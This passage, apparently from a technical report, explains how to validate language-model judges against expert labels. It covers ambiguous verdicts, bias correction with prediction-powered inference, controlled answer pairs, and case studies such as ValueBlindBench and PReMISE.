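Sometimes more than one verdict is reasonable. Briefing A mentions a risk in half a sentence, and physicians could reasonably disagree about whether that "explains the main risk". Suppose four of ten physicians accept only "met", two accept only "not met", and four accept either. If they must each choose one and the four who accept either choose "not met", the majority label is "not met" by six to four. A judge that answers "met" is then counted as wrong, although eight of the ten physicians would accept its verdict.

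Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, compare making people pick one verdict with asking them to mark every verdict they consider reasonable. They prove that the full set of acceptable verdicts can't be recovered from forced choices unless the options include one for "either is reasonable". The problem is worst when people and judges resolve ambiguous cases in opposite directions, because their measured agreement is then a poor measure of whether they would accept the same verdicts.

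Researchers tested five judges on online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", and nobody had measured how many people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers had to assume a share. If the share was 20% or less, picking the judge that best matched the majority label correctly selected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it was 30%, the method still selected Claude, but Mistral Small was a better choice, because its decisions on which comments to filter matched people's 84% of the time, compared with 55% for Claude.

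In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, collecting three ratings per answer instead of one improved the choice of judge more than any other change they tried. When raters could also answer "either is reasonable", one rating did about as well as three without that option.

Adjudication, in which someone reviews disputed verdicts and sets a final label, works well when the dispute is about a fact. For example, rereading the record should settle whether an agent disclosed its instructions. Adjudication is less suitable when two physicians disagree on how cautious advice should be, because the final label records one opinion and hides the other.

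Researchers need each physician's original verdict, as well as the final label, to tell which of a judge's disagreements are likely to be real mistakes. Suppose physicians agree on 80 answers and split on 20. One judge departs from the final label on 10 of the split answers, and another departs from it on 10 of the unanimous ones. Both are 90% accurate against the final labels, but the second is much more likely to be making real mistakes because it contradicts unanimous physicians.

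### Choosing experts and answers

The experts should understand the decision the answers are meant to inform. For the hospital briefings, an emergency physician understands the danger of an overcrowded department, but someone who runs the ambulance service may know better how diversion affects neighbouring hospitals. A study needs both, and neither should have written the rubric. A job title alone isn't enough to qualify someone as an expert. GDPval required at least four years' experience and tested candidates with an interview and a quiz, while Peng and colleagues chose annotation teams by their accuracy on a pilot set.

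If the test pools groups of experts with different priorities, a judge that follows the larger group can pass while often contradicting the smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when both views matter.

Choosing the answers at random gives a fair estimate of overall accuracy but can miss rare, serious errors. Suppose 3 of 100 briefings contain dangerous advice. Three physicians fail those three briefings, the judge approves them, and everyone agrees on the other 97. The judge trails each physician by only 3 percentage points, so it passes the alternative annotator test even with the strictest suggested allowance, 0.1, despite missing every dangerous briefing.

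The judge therefore needs to be tested on a separate, fairly large set of dangerous answers. If a judge catches all 50 dangerous answers in a set, its true miss rate could still be nearly 6%. If 2% of answers are dangerous, finding 50 by random sampling would take about 2,500 expert readings, or more than 2,500 hours at GDPval's pace.

Experts can find such errors with less reading if they focus on answers where the errors are likely. These include answers on topics where bad advice has caused harm before, answers on which two judges disagree, and answers with a deliberately inserted serious mistake. Experts should also read some answers that every judge scored highly, in case the judges share an error.

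Majority voting can also hide a rare error. If one physician in three notices that a recommended drug is unsafe for the patient, the final label will be "safe" by two votes to one, and a judge that agrees with that label will be scored as correct. A single warning of serious harm should therefore send the answer to another expert, along with the physician's written reason.

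## Correcting judge scores with a small expert-labelled sample

Experts can rarely read every answer, so a team might have judge scores for 2,000 hospital briefings but expert scores for only 100. Teams usually check that the judge agrees with the experts on those 100, then analyse all the judge's scores as if experts had given them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites published papers that do this and shows that this practice can produce a highly significant difference where expert scores show none. A safer method also uses the expert scores to estimate the judge's average error and remove it.

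### When the error depends on the system

Suppose System A writes short briefings and System B writes long ones. Experts read five briefings from each system and give each briefing a score out of 12. The judge gives A's briefings the same scores as the experts, but adds 2 points to each of B's because they are long.

| System | Expert scores | Expert average | Judge scores | Judge average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
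| A | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 | 7 |

The experts put A ahead by 1 point, but the judge puts B ahead by 1 point. Across all ten briefings, the judge's scores still have a correlation of 0.94 with the experts' and a weighted kappa (with squared penalties) of 0.89. Agreement is high because most of the variation is between good and bad briefings from the same system, and the judge tracks that variation perfectly.

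With 500 briefings per system in the same proportions, B's false lead would be more than five standard errors from zero.

If $b$ is the judge's average score for a system minus the experts' average, then

$$\text{measured lead of A} = \text{true lead of A} + b_A - b_B$$

Here that is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. A bonus that both systems receive equally would cancel out.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, writes the bias as

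$$b = \alpha(1-p) - \beta p$$

where $p$ is the share of answers that deserve to pass, $\alpha$ is the share of bad answers the judge passes, and $\beta$ is the share of good answers it fails. Because $p$ is in the formula, a judge can distort a comparison even if its error rates are the same for both systems. Suppose it passes 20% of bad answers and fails 10% of good ones, and the two systems deserve pass rates of 80% and 40%. The judge reports 76% and 48%, so a gap of 40 points shrinks to 28. Equal error rates can't reverse the gap as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones. A reversal requires error rates that differ between the systems.

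Such differences are common. Pombal and colleagues found one on HealthBench, where some judges overscored their own answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five current models judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had already voted on, covering nine systems. With a win counted as 1 and a loss as 0, GPT-6 Luna scored Anthropic's systems 0.245 higher than people did, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them 0.104 lower. Claude Opus 4 came seventh of nine in the human ranking, but two larger Claude judges ranked it fourth.

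The judges' rankings correlated with the human ranking at 0.17 to 0.89 (Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order). Three of the five judges could not reliably reproduce the human result on 26% to 70% of the clearer pairings, even with up to 100 verdicts per pairing. Requiring two judges from different companies to agree helped mainly by screening out Luna's errors. Of Luna's 14 significant results, 7 matched the human ones. When Haiku also had to reach the same result, 7 of 8 matched, but the other 15 of the 23 pairings had no result.

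Luna ran with reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. The human reference was a single vote per comparison, so these gaps measure how the judges differ from Arena voters, who may themselves be wrong. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar bias in leaderboard data, where a GPT-4 judge favoured models from its own provider. It concluded that collecting more data in the same way would not remove this bias.

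### Adding the average gap

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed the correction for scientists who have many machine predictions and few careful measurements. For any answer, the expert's score $Y$ equals the judge's score $f$ plus the gap between them:

$$Y = f + (Y - f)$$

The average expert score is therefore the average judge score plus the average gap. The judge can supply the first average cheaply, and a random sample with expert scores gives an estimate of the second:

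$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - f_j)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ estimates the average score the experts would have given, $N$ is the number of answers that only the judge has scored, and $n$ is the number that both have scored. The two averages come from separate answers, so their variances add up. The standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n}}$$

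where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $\sigma_{Y-f}$ is that of the gaps. A judge with a large but constant bias does no harm, because the gaps then hardly vary. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for pass-or-fail verdicts the estimate is right on average however few labels there are. Having few labels makes it less precise.

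Suppose the judge scores 1,000 briefings from each system, with averages of 6.0 for A and 7.0 for B and a standard deviation of 3. Experts and the judge both score another 50 from each system, chosen at random. The experts' scores are on average 0.1 higher than the judge's for A and 1.8 lower for B, and the gaps have a standard deviation of 1. The corrected averages are 6.1 for A and 5.2 for B, each with a standard error of

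$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{1000} + \frac{1^2}{50}} = \sqrt{0.009 + 0.020} = 0.17$$

A therefore leads by 0.9, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.17^2 + 0.17^2} = 0.24$. The table compares this with other ways of analysing the same data, assuming that A leads by 0.8 in the experts' own scores:

| Method | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −1.0 | 0.13 | −1.26 to −0.74 |
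| Expert scores only, 50 per system | 0.8 | 0.60 | −0.38 to 1.98 |
| Judge's scores minus the estimated bias | 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.64 to 1.16 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.43 to 1.37 |

The uncorrected scores favour the wrong system, and there are too few expert scores to show which system is better on their own. Subtracting the estimated bias gives the right winner but overstates the confidence, because it treats the gaps of 0.1 and −1.8 as exact when another 50 briefings would have given different ones. Intervals as narrow as 0.64 to 1.16 would contain the true lead only about 73% of the time, so a team comparing two equally good systems would report a difference 27% of the time instead of 5%.

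The correction can do harm if the judge is poor. If the judge's scores had nothing to do with the experts', the gaps would vary more than the expert scores themselves, and the team would do better to ignore the judge. A refinement called PPI++ therefore gives the judge a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}} - \bar f_{\text{labelled}})$$

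Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the formula above, and setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the experts' average alone. The weight $\lambda$ is calculated from the labelled sample, so it is uncertain when there are few labels. To account for this, evalstats, the free software Arawjo released with the study, adjusts the weight and widens the interval.

### Each system needs its own labels

Labelling answers from every system is expensive, so a team may want to measure the judge's errors once and reuse the figures. An older correction from disease screening, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, seems to allow this:

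$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of answers the judge passes, $q_1$ is the share of good answers it passes, and $q_0$ is the share of bad answers it fails. The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) used this estimator on Chatbot Arena data. Raw judge verdicts could change the ranking of six models, and the estimator brought the bias in their win rates close to zero.

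Reusing the figures works only if the judge makes the same errors on every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers, by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate in biology by 4.8 percentage points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates were:

| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
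|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Correcting both models' scores with shared labels made the wrong answer much worse. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so no single set of error rates fitted both, and dividing by a small J magnified the mismatch. Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the Rogan–Gladen interval became too wide to use.

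PPI++ identified the right winner but estimated its lead at three times the true value, which the interval excluded. An unlucky sample may partly explain this. In mathematics, where the two models were almost equal and the judge was better, PPI++ estimated a difference close to zero. No correction was dependable for the biology answers, so Fiedler recommends reporting J separately for each system and making weaker claims when J is low.

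### More false positives at higher agreement

Arawjo used simulations to test how well agreement predicts false findings. The simulated judges scored groups with varying amounts of random noise and bias towards one group. The groups' true scores were equal, so ordinary significance tests on the judges' scores should find a difference 5% of the time.

For grades from 1 to 5, the false-positive rate peaked where weighted kappa was between about 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to 5% only above 0.99. For continuous scores, the rate kept rising as the correlation with the true scores rose. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the rate fell as kappa rose, but it could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

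A likely explanation is that noise lowers the judge's agreement with experts but also hides its bias. Suppose two systems are equally good, each has 100 answers, and the judge adds 0.3 standard deviations to one system's scores. If the judge has no random noise, its scores have a 0.99 correlation with the experts', and a test finds a false difference 56% of the time. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, the correlation falls to 0.70 and the false positive rate to 32%. If the noise's standard deviation is three times as large, the correlation is 0.32 and the false positive rate is 10%.

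For a given bias, a more precise judge makes the false difference easier to detect. Simulated judges with no bias towards either group had a false-positive rate of 5% whatever their agreement, so the simulations don't show that better agreement is harmful. In the largest set of simulations, tests corrected by prediction-powered inference had an average false-positive rate of 4.7% for biased judges.

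Arawjo also used four collections of real answers, human scores and judge scores. The setup was deliberately harsh because a different judge scored each group, which made differences between judges look like differences between groups. Uncorrected tests found a false difference in 57% to 97% of trials on average, depending on the test, while corrected tests did so in 4% to 6%.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In another demonstration, a developer tells a feedback tool to write more plainly, which makes its text shorter. The scores were simulated with a true improvement of 1.5 points out of 25 and a judge that gives longer text higher scores. The judge's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with the labels but showed no improvement between versions (a difference of −0.08 points). After correction with 15 labels per version, the estimated improvement was 1.43 points, with an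 interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

### Six judges and 860 essays

In an example with real scores, Arawjo used 860 essays by students in the United States who were learning English. Two trained raters scored each essay on a scale from 1 to 5. The essays covered four topics, and the raters' average scores were almost equal across topics, between 3.06 and 3.15. Six language models, each from a different provider, also scored every essay, and Arawjo averaged the models' scores.

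The paper presents this as the work of an imaginary researcher who can afford human scores for only 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. On those essays, weighted kappa between the averaged judges and the raters is 0.66, which many papers would call "substantial". The researcher then runs a Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares several groups by the ranks of their scores:

| Scores used | p-value |
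|---|---|
| Judges' scores for all 860 essays, uncorrected | 0.00019 |
| Trained raters' scores for all 860 essays | 0.47 |
| Judges' scores, corrected with 30 labels per topic | 0.31 |

In the uncorrected test, three of the six pairs of topics also differed significantly, mostly because of small biases that varied by topic. The judges scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high on average, and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. Averaging the six judges' scores did not cancel these errors.

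The correction worked for most random samples of labelled essays. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples, the corrected test found a significant difference in 5% of them. The uncorrected test doesn't use the labels, so it finds a significant difference every time. However, Arawjo chose the four topics because the raters' scores barely differed, so the example shows that this mistake can happen but not how often.

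### How much the judge adds

A corrected analysis is more precise than the labels alone, and the gain can be expressed as an effective sample size, the number of expert labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of labelled answers per group, $N$ is the total number per group, and $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between judge and expert scores, calculated to match the planned test. In the essay study, $n$ was 30, $N$ averaged 215 and $\rho^2$ was 0.42:

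$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30}{1 - 0.42 \times (1 - 30/215)} = \frac{30}{0.639} \approx 47$$

Having six models score every essay was therefore worth about 17 more human-scored essays per topic. Even with unlimited judged essays, the figure would have risen only to 52, because the judges' correlation with the raters limits the gain. If $\rho^2$ had been 0.8, the same labels would have been worth about 96.

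As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests aiming for a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and discarding the judge if $\rho^2$ is below 0.2. If an expert can score 17 more essays in an afternoon, it may be simpler to have the expert score them.

### Validating the comparison

The same judge can be accurate enough for one comparison but misleading for another. Crayton therefore argues that researchers should validate the exact difference they plan to report, not only the judge.

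In the case study, six models answered questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist, then received follow-up prompts that pressured them in different ways. An automatic scorer flagged answers that made unsupported claims, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, a language-model judge. On a balanced sample of 288 answers, its F1 score against a separate reference model was 0.916.

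That overall figure covered very different error rates. The scorer wrongly flagged 2.6% of sound answers under one prompt and 33.3% under another. Those rates come from only 38 and 21 sound answers, and a test across all six prompts did not rule out chance. Crayton then made a more direct check, in which the scorer and the reference model labelled answers from the same 300 combinations of model and question under each prompt. The figures are differences in the share of answers with unsupported claims, in percentage points:

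| Comparison | Scorer | Reference model | 95% interval for reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing certainty, against a neutral prompt | +9.3 | +2.3 | −3.2 to 7.8 |
| Certainty plus a claim that the thing exists, against a neutral prompt | +11.3 | +7.0 | 2.1 to 11.8 |
| Certainty plus that claim, against telling the model to assume it exists | −16.3 | −16.7 | −22.3 to −11.1 |

The first finding largely disappears, the second shrinks, and the third hardly changes. Nobody could have told them apart from the F1 score.

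Crayton also tried a Rogan–Gladen correction on the second comparison, using the 48 labelled answers per prompt from the balanced sample. It gave +3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, which is too wide to support any conclusion. Labelling the same cases under both prompts was more informative, but the full exercise took 2,400 ratings.

The reference labels came from language models, not people. A second reference model agreed with the first on about 95% of them, but both could make the same error. The case study therefore shows that a comparison can depend on which automatic method labels the answers, but it does not establish which method is right.

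The equivalent check for two systems that write hospital briefings is to have experts score both systems' answers to the same randomly chosen prompts. The team can then test whether one system leads by the same margin in the judge's scores as in the experts'. Crayton recommends deciding beforehand how large a difference between the two margins is acceptable, and repeating the check whenever the prompts, the judge or the systems change. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that, among fifteen judges, length bias was strong in the cheap models and absent in the most capable ones, which is another reason to repeat the check for each new judge.

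### Choosing the labelled answers

The correction assumes that the gaps between judge and expert scores are similar in the labelled sample and the unlabelled outputs, so the sample has to be random within each system. In Arawjo's simulations, depending on the test, the highest false-positive rate in any setting was 10% to 12.5% with random labelling and 18% to 59% with non-random labelling.

Answers that a team selected to find faults don't belong in the expert-labelled sample, because they distort the estimate of average error. In Crayton's study, when the scorer flagged an answer to the neutral prompt, the reference model agreed 67% of the time in a sample of cases chosen for difficulty and 96% of the time in the balanced sample.

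The labelled answers also have to stay separate from those used to tune the judge. If a developer reads the disagreements and rewrites the judge's instructions to fix them, the judge will match the experts better on those answers than on the rest, and the estimated gap between judge and expert scores will be too small.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels per system, and the software gives no corrected result with fewer than 15. Detecting small differences takes many more. In the briefing example, a lead of 0.3 points would only just be statistically significant with about 370 labels and 1,000 judge scores per system, or about 93 labels and 10,000 judge scores per system.

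If the judge and experts agree on all 30 answers in a small sample, the formula treats the judge as perfect, even though the judge could still disagree with the experts on nearly 10% of all answers. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labelled answers for each system, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low, and disclosing this in the results.

The expert labels have to be trustworthy, because the correction moves the judge's average score towards the experts' average. If the experts give extra credit for length, the corrected average will include it.

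The correction also does not fix faults in the rubric that the experts applied. With the original briefing rubric, the physician and the judge agree on every verdict, so the gap is zero and the correction changes nothing.

The formula also works if the experts set the rubric aside and score how useful each briefing would be to the manager. The corrected average would then estimate usefulness as the experts see it. If the rubric scores had a $\rho^2$ of only 0.1 with those ratings, expert labels on 30 of the 215 answers would be worth about 33 labels, so the judge's scores would add almost nothing.

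## Test answers that separate substance from presentation

If the experts and the judge both give extra credit for headings, comparing their scores can't reveal this bias. A more direct check is to change only the headings and see whether the score changes. The two versions form a controlled pair, meaning they differ in substance or in presentation, but not both.

### Writing the pairs

Briefing B, the long one that wrongly recommends accepting more ambulances, can supply several pairs. An editor makes one change at a time and predicts what a sound score should do:

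| Change to Briefing B | What stays the same | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it to a third of its length | The recommendation and every fact the manager needs | About the same |
| Reverse the recommendation | Length, headings and figures | Much higher |
| Turn headings and lists into plain paragraphs | Every claim | About the same, or slightly lower if it is harder to read |

Another useful test compares a confident, wrong briefing, such as Briefing B, with a short, correct one, such as Briefing A. Substance and presentation both differ, so this isn't a controlled pair. The test shows whether presentation can outweigh a wrong recommendation, and the controlled pairs then help to identify which feature is responsible.

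An edit can change more than the editor intended. If the editor reverses the recommendation but leaves in a communication plan that tells staff to keep accepting ambulances, the judge's score may reflect the contradiction instead of the better advice. Shortening a briefing can remove a caveat that the manager needs. Someone who knows the subject should therefore compare the two versions before the judge scores them.

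Before scoring starts, the team should also write down its predictions and how large a departure from them it will tolerate. Otherwise, it can easily find an excuse for a surprising result. The judge then scores each version separately, mixed in with ordinary answers and not labelled as a test. Repeating the scoring shows how much of a change in score could be due to chance.

Test answers known to be wrong are useful because ordinary samples may contain few errors. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a study at the National University of Singapore, tested how well 14 language models could check feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught fewer than 25% of the errors. If 90% of a sample is correct, a judge with rates of 96% and 25% is right about 89% of the sample but misses three-quarters of the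 errors.

### Comparing the two changes

A simple ratio summarises the results:

$$\text{presentation-to-substance ratio} = \frac{\text{average score change when only presentation changes}}{\text{average score change when only substance changes}}$$

Only the size of each average matters, not whether the score rose or fell. A ratio near 0 means that presentation has little effect.

With the added criterion "the figures support the recommendation", the briefing rubric totals 13 points. Briefing B scores 10/13. If the editor reverses its recommendation, the figures support it and the briefing scores 13/13, an increase of 0.23.

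If the editor instead removes the headings from the original Briefing B, the briefing loses the point for a headed summary. Suppose the judge also overlooks the risks once they are in an ordinary paragraph, so the briefing loses another 2 points. The score falls to 7/13, also a change of 0.23. The ratio is 0.23 / 0.23 = 1, so the headings affect the score as much as the right advice does.

One of the three lost points comes from the rubric and the other two from the judge, so a more careful judge would still leave a third of the effect. With the original five criteria, reversing the recommendation doesn't change the score, so the ratio has a zero in the denominator and is undefined in the case where the rubric fails worst. A team should therefore publish both score changes alongside the ratio.

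The ratio also depends on how drastic the edits are. Reversing a recommendation is a bigger change than altering one figure, so two judges' ratios are comparable only if both scored the same pairs.

### Investment decisions scored before the returns arrive

An investment can take years to prove good or bad, so it is tempting to have a judge score the written reasons for it instead. In *ValueBlindBench*, Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026) tested when such scores are sound enough to publish. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions, thresholds and analysis before collecting any data.

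Four language models made decisions about cryptocurrency holdings. For each decision, a model received 60 one-minute price records, the current portfolio and limits on what it could do. It chose a few trades and wrote a short rationale. Each model made 250 decisions across five market periods, for a total of 1,000.

The researchers added 100 control rationales. Half were long, confident and wrong. The other half were correct and unhedged, cited at least three features of the market data, and were no longer than 60 tokens. The scores did not depend on whether a trade made money.

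Three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored all 1,100 decision records from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The same three models had also written three-quarters of the ordinary rationales. To measure agreement, Chang and colleagues calculated weighted kappa for each pair of judges and took the average. The result determined what they could publish:

| Average weighted kappa | Permitted claim |
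|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | A ranking, or a claim about one quality |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | A finding about the scoring method only |
| Below 0.2 | No ranking |

Agreement on the total score was 0.72, well above the threshold, but agreement on the six individual qualities varied widely. It was 0.94 for whether the trades were coherent and only 0.20 for constraint awareness, meaning whether the rationale considered the limits. The researchers therefore downgraded three statistically significant differences between models on constraint awareness to tentative findings. If they had checked agreement only on the total score, they could have published all three as firm findings.

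These thresholds are a matter of choice, and constraint awareness, with a kappa of 0.2022, was barely above the lowest band. When Chang and colleagues tried stricter thresholds of 0.5 and 0.25, it fell into that band, though the total score still passed.

Vague wording was part of the problem. The researchers rewrote the constraint criterion so that a top mark required explicit arithmetic showing that the trade stayed within the limits on cash, position size and borrowing. When GPT-5.5 rescored 120 rationales using the new wording, the average mark fell by 0.42 points, and Qwen3-235B replaced Claude as the highest-scoring model on this criterion. Claude had apparently received credit under the original wording for discussing the limits without checking the numbers. Only one judge applied the new wording, so the test doesn't show whether it would improve agreement between judges.

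A ranking also had to hold when any one judge was removed. Claude stayed first even without the scores it gave, so favouritism towards itself doesn't explain its lead. The averages of the other three models were within 0.03 points of one another, and their order changed when Claude's scores were left out, so Chang and colleagues reported them as tied.

The control rationales exposed a fault that the agreement figures had missed:

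| Type of rationale | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.35 |
| Long, confident and wrong | 1.44 |
| Short and correct | 1.54 |

The confident wrong rationales scored in the bottom quarter of the ordinary range, as the researchers had predicted, so their length and confidence did not mislead the judges. For the short, correct rationales, a score within 0.3 points of the ordinary average would have meant that the judges scored substance, and a score more than 0.5 points below it would have indicated a bias. These rationales scored 2.81 points below that average, only 0.10 points above the wrong ones.

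Of Gemini's 250 rationales, 84.4% were shorter than 60 tokens, compared with none of Claude's, so a penalty for short answers would fall mainly on Gemini. Chang and colleagues therefore qualified their claim about Claude. Its lead under this rubric doesn't show that it made the best investment decisions or that it would still lead if short rationales were treated more fairly.

### Did the short rationales leave something out?

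The rubric also covers how a rationale handles uncertainty and sizes a position. The short rationales contained no hedging by design, and 60 tokens leave little room for position sizes and limits. An investment committee could reasonably want all of this content. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't fully separate a dislike of brief writing from a fair penalty for missing content.

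Their figures do allow a rough check. The six qualities have equal weight, so suppose the short rationales received the lowest mark, 1, for uncertainty, position size and constraints. To average 1.54 overall, they must have averaged

$$\frac{6 \times 1.54 - 3}{3} = 2.08$$

on the other three qualities, which are coherent trades, suitable risk and use of information. If they scored above 1 on any of the first group, this figure would be even lower. It is a poor mark for rationales that were correct by design and cited at least three features of the data. Missing content therefore probably doesn't explain the whole penalty.

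Length alone doesn't explain it either. Chang and colleagues describe a sharp penalty for rationales shorter than about 60 tokens, but most of Gemini's ordinary rationales were below that length and scored well. The overall average of 4.35 and the near-tie among three models imply that Gemini averaged at least 4.1. If its short rationales had scored 1.54, its average could not have exceeded 2.1.

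The control rationales may have been much shorter than Gemini's, or their lack of hedging may have lowered their scores more than their length did. True controlled pairs would help settle this. An editor could remove only the hedging or only the position size from one of Gemini's high-scoring rationales, or keep every claim and halve its word count. Chang and colleagues propose similar tests for future work, including rationales matched for length, paraphrases that preserve the facts and edits that reverse them.

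### High scores that defeat the purpose of a criterion

Changing the rubric can affect scores as much as changing the answers. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats a rubric as a measurement specification, so one judge with two rubrics counts as two measuring instruments. In the paper's example, a shop allows 30 days to return electronics, and a judge uses a rubric to score replies on whether they are helpful, factual and clear. The judge may give a high score to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day limit.

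PReMISE tests the judge and rubric together. It checks whether the criteria are well formed, whether scores are reliable, whether scores match human preferences, and whether an answer can score highly while violating a criterion's purpose. For the last check, one model writes answers intended to do this, and another model, which isn't shown the scores, judges whether each answer violates the purpose. The fool rate is the share of these answers that violate the purpose and still score at least 7 out of 10.

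Roy and colleagues compared six methods of producing general rubrics, using four collections of human preferences. No method was best on every measure. Agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was also a poor guide to the fool rate:

| Method | Agreement between judges | Fool rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% |
| Inverse CAI | 0.56 | 51.7% |
| PReMISE, before repair | 0.53 | 46.4% |
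| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% |

AgentEval and Inverse CAI had almost the same agreement but very different fool rates. Auto-Rubric had the lowest agreement and the lowest fool rate, although on one of the four collections its criteria applied to only 3% of prompts on average.

The researchers then repaired their own rubrics. Some repairs state what should not earn credit, and others cap the score when an answer fails an essential requirement. They kept a repair only if it lowered the fool rate without reducing agreement on a separate set of examples. In the final test, the fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while alpha fell slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the condition on agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488.

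The repaired rubrics predicted human preferences on ordinary answers no better than before (64.9% accuracy, compared with 65.0%). A team that tested only ordinary answers would have concluded the repair achieved nothing. A different repair kept only criteria on which the answers people preferred usually scored higher. It raised accuracy to 68.6% but lowered the fool rate only to 43.2%.

The fool rate applies to one criterion at a time, so an answer that fools one may still lose points on others. It also depends on the model that checks for violations, and human annotators confirmed 72.7% of the violations this model reported. If that share was the same before and after the repair, the fool rates would be nearer 34% and 26%. Roy and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because stronger attempts might find more faults, but the checking model's false alarms inflate the figures.

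### Google's guidance on auditing judges

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes three kinds of check that Google recommended in October 2026 to companies that use language models as judges. A team should score the same output several times, since large swings in the score suggest an ambiguous rubric. It should measure how well the judge agrees with human experts, correcting for chance. It should also use several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models for each output.

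The correction for chance matters most for lenient judges. In the example based on the AICET figures, the judge that was right on 89% of the sample would have a kappa of only 0.25.

Scoring an answer repeatedly can't reveal a judge's steady preference for headings, and a second model may share that preference. In *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, an article from Amazon's research arm, Podkopaev (2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated, but this doesn't help if every judge on the panel favours answers with headings.

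Google recommends one criterion per judge so that polished writing is less likely to raise scores for accuracy. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues give another reason to consider this in a recent paper, *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They found that a judge can reach one verdict on a rule when checking it alone and another when checking it as part of a larger set. When the verdicts conflicted, the judge was almost always more lenient with the larger set. In one case, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 decided that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it checked that rule alone, but found no violation when it checked the reply against OpenAI's full Model Spec, which contains the same rule.

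For every model Liao and colleagues tested, this inconsistency grew with the number of rules. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which verdict is right, and a judge that checks one rule at a time could be too strict. To help decide, an editor could create a controlled pair by writing a version of the melatonin reply that clearly complies with the rule. The team could then see which way of judging distinguishes it from the original.

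Google's checks, as Lagonsin describes them, compare a judge with itself, with experts and with other models. None of them changes an answer's presentation while keeping its content fixed, so a team that follows the advice would still need to add controlled pairs. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, another Google guide, recommends testing a new judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. A team could create the pairs without much extra work by editing a few of those examples, then check whether the judge's scores change as predicted.

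### What constructed answers can miss

Constructed answers may not resemble real ones. The confident wrong rationales in ValueBlindBench were deliberately wrong, and a model asked to give good advice may make subtler mistakes that a judge would miss even if it caught the deliberate ones. Editing real answers as lightly as possible reduces this problem, especially if the inserted mistakes are ones that models have made.

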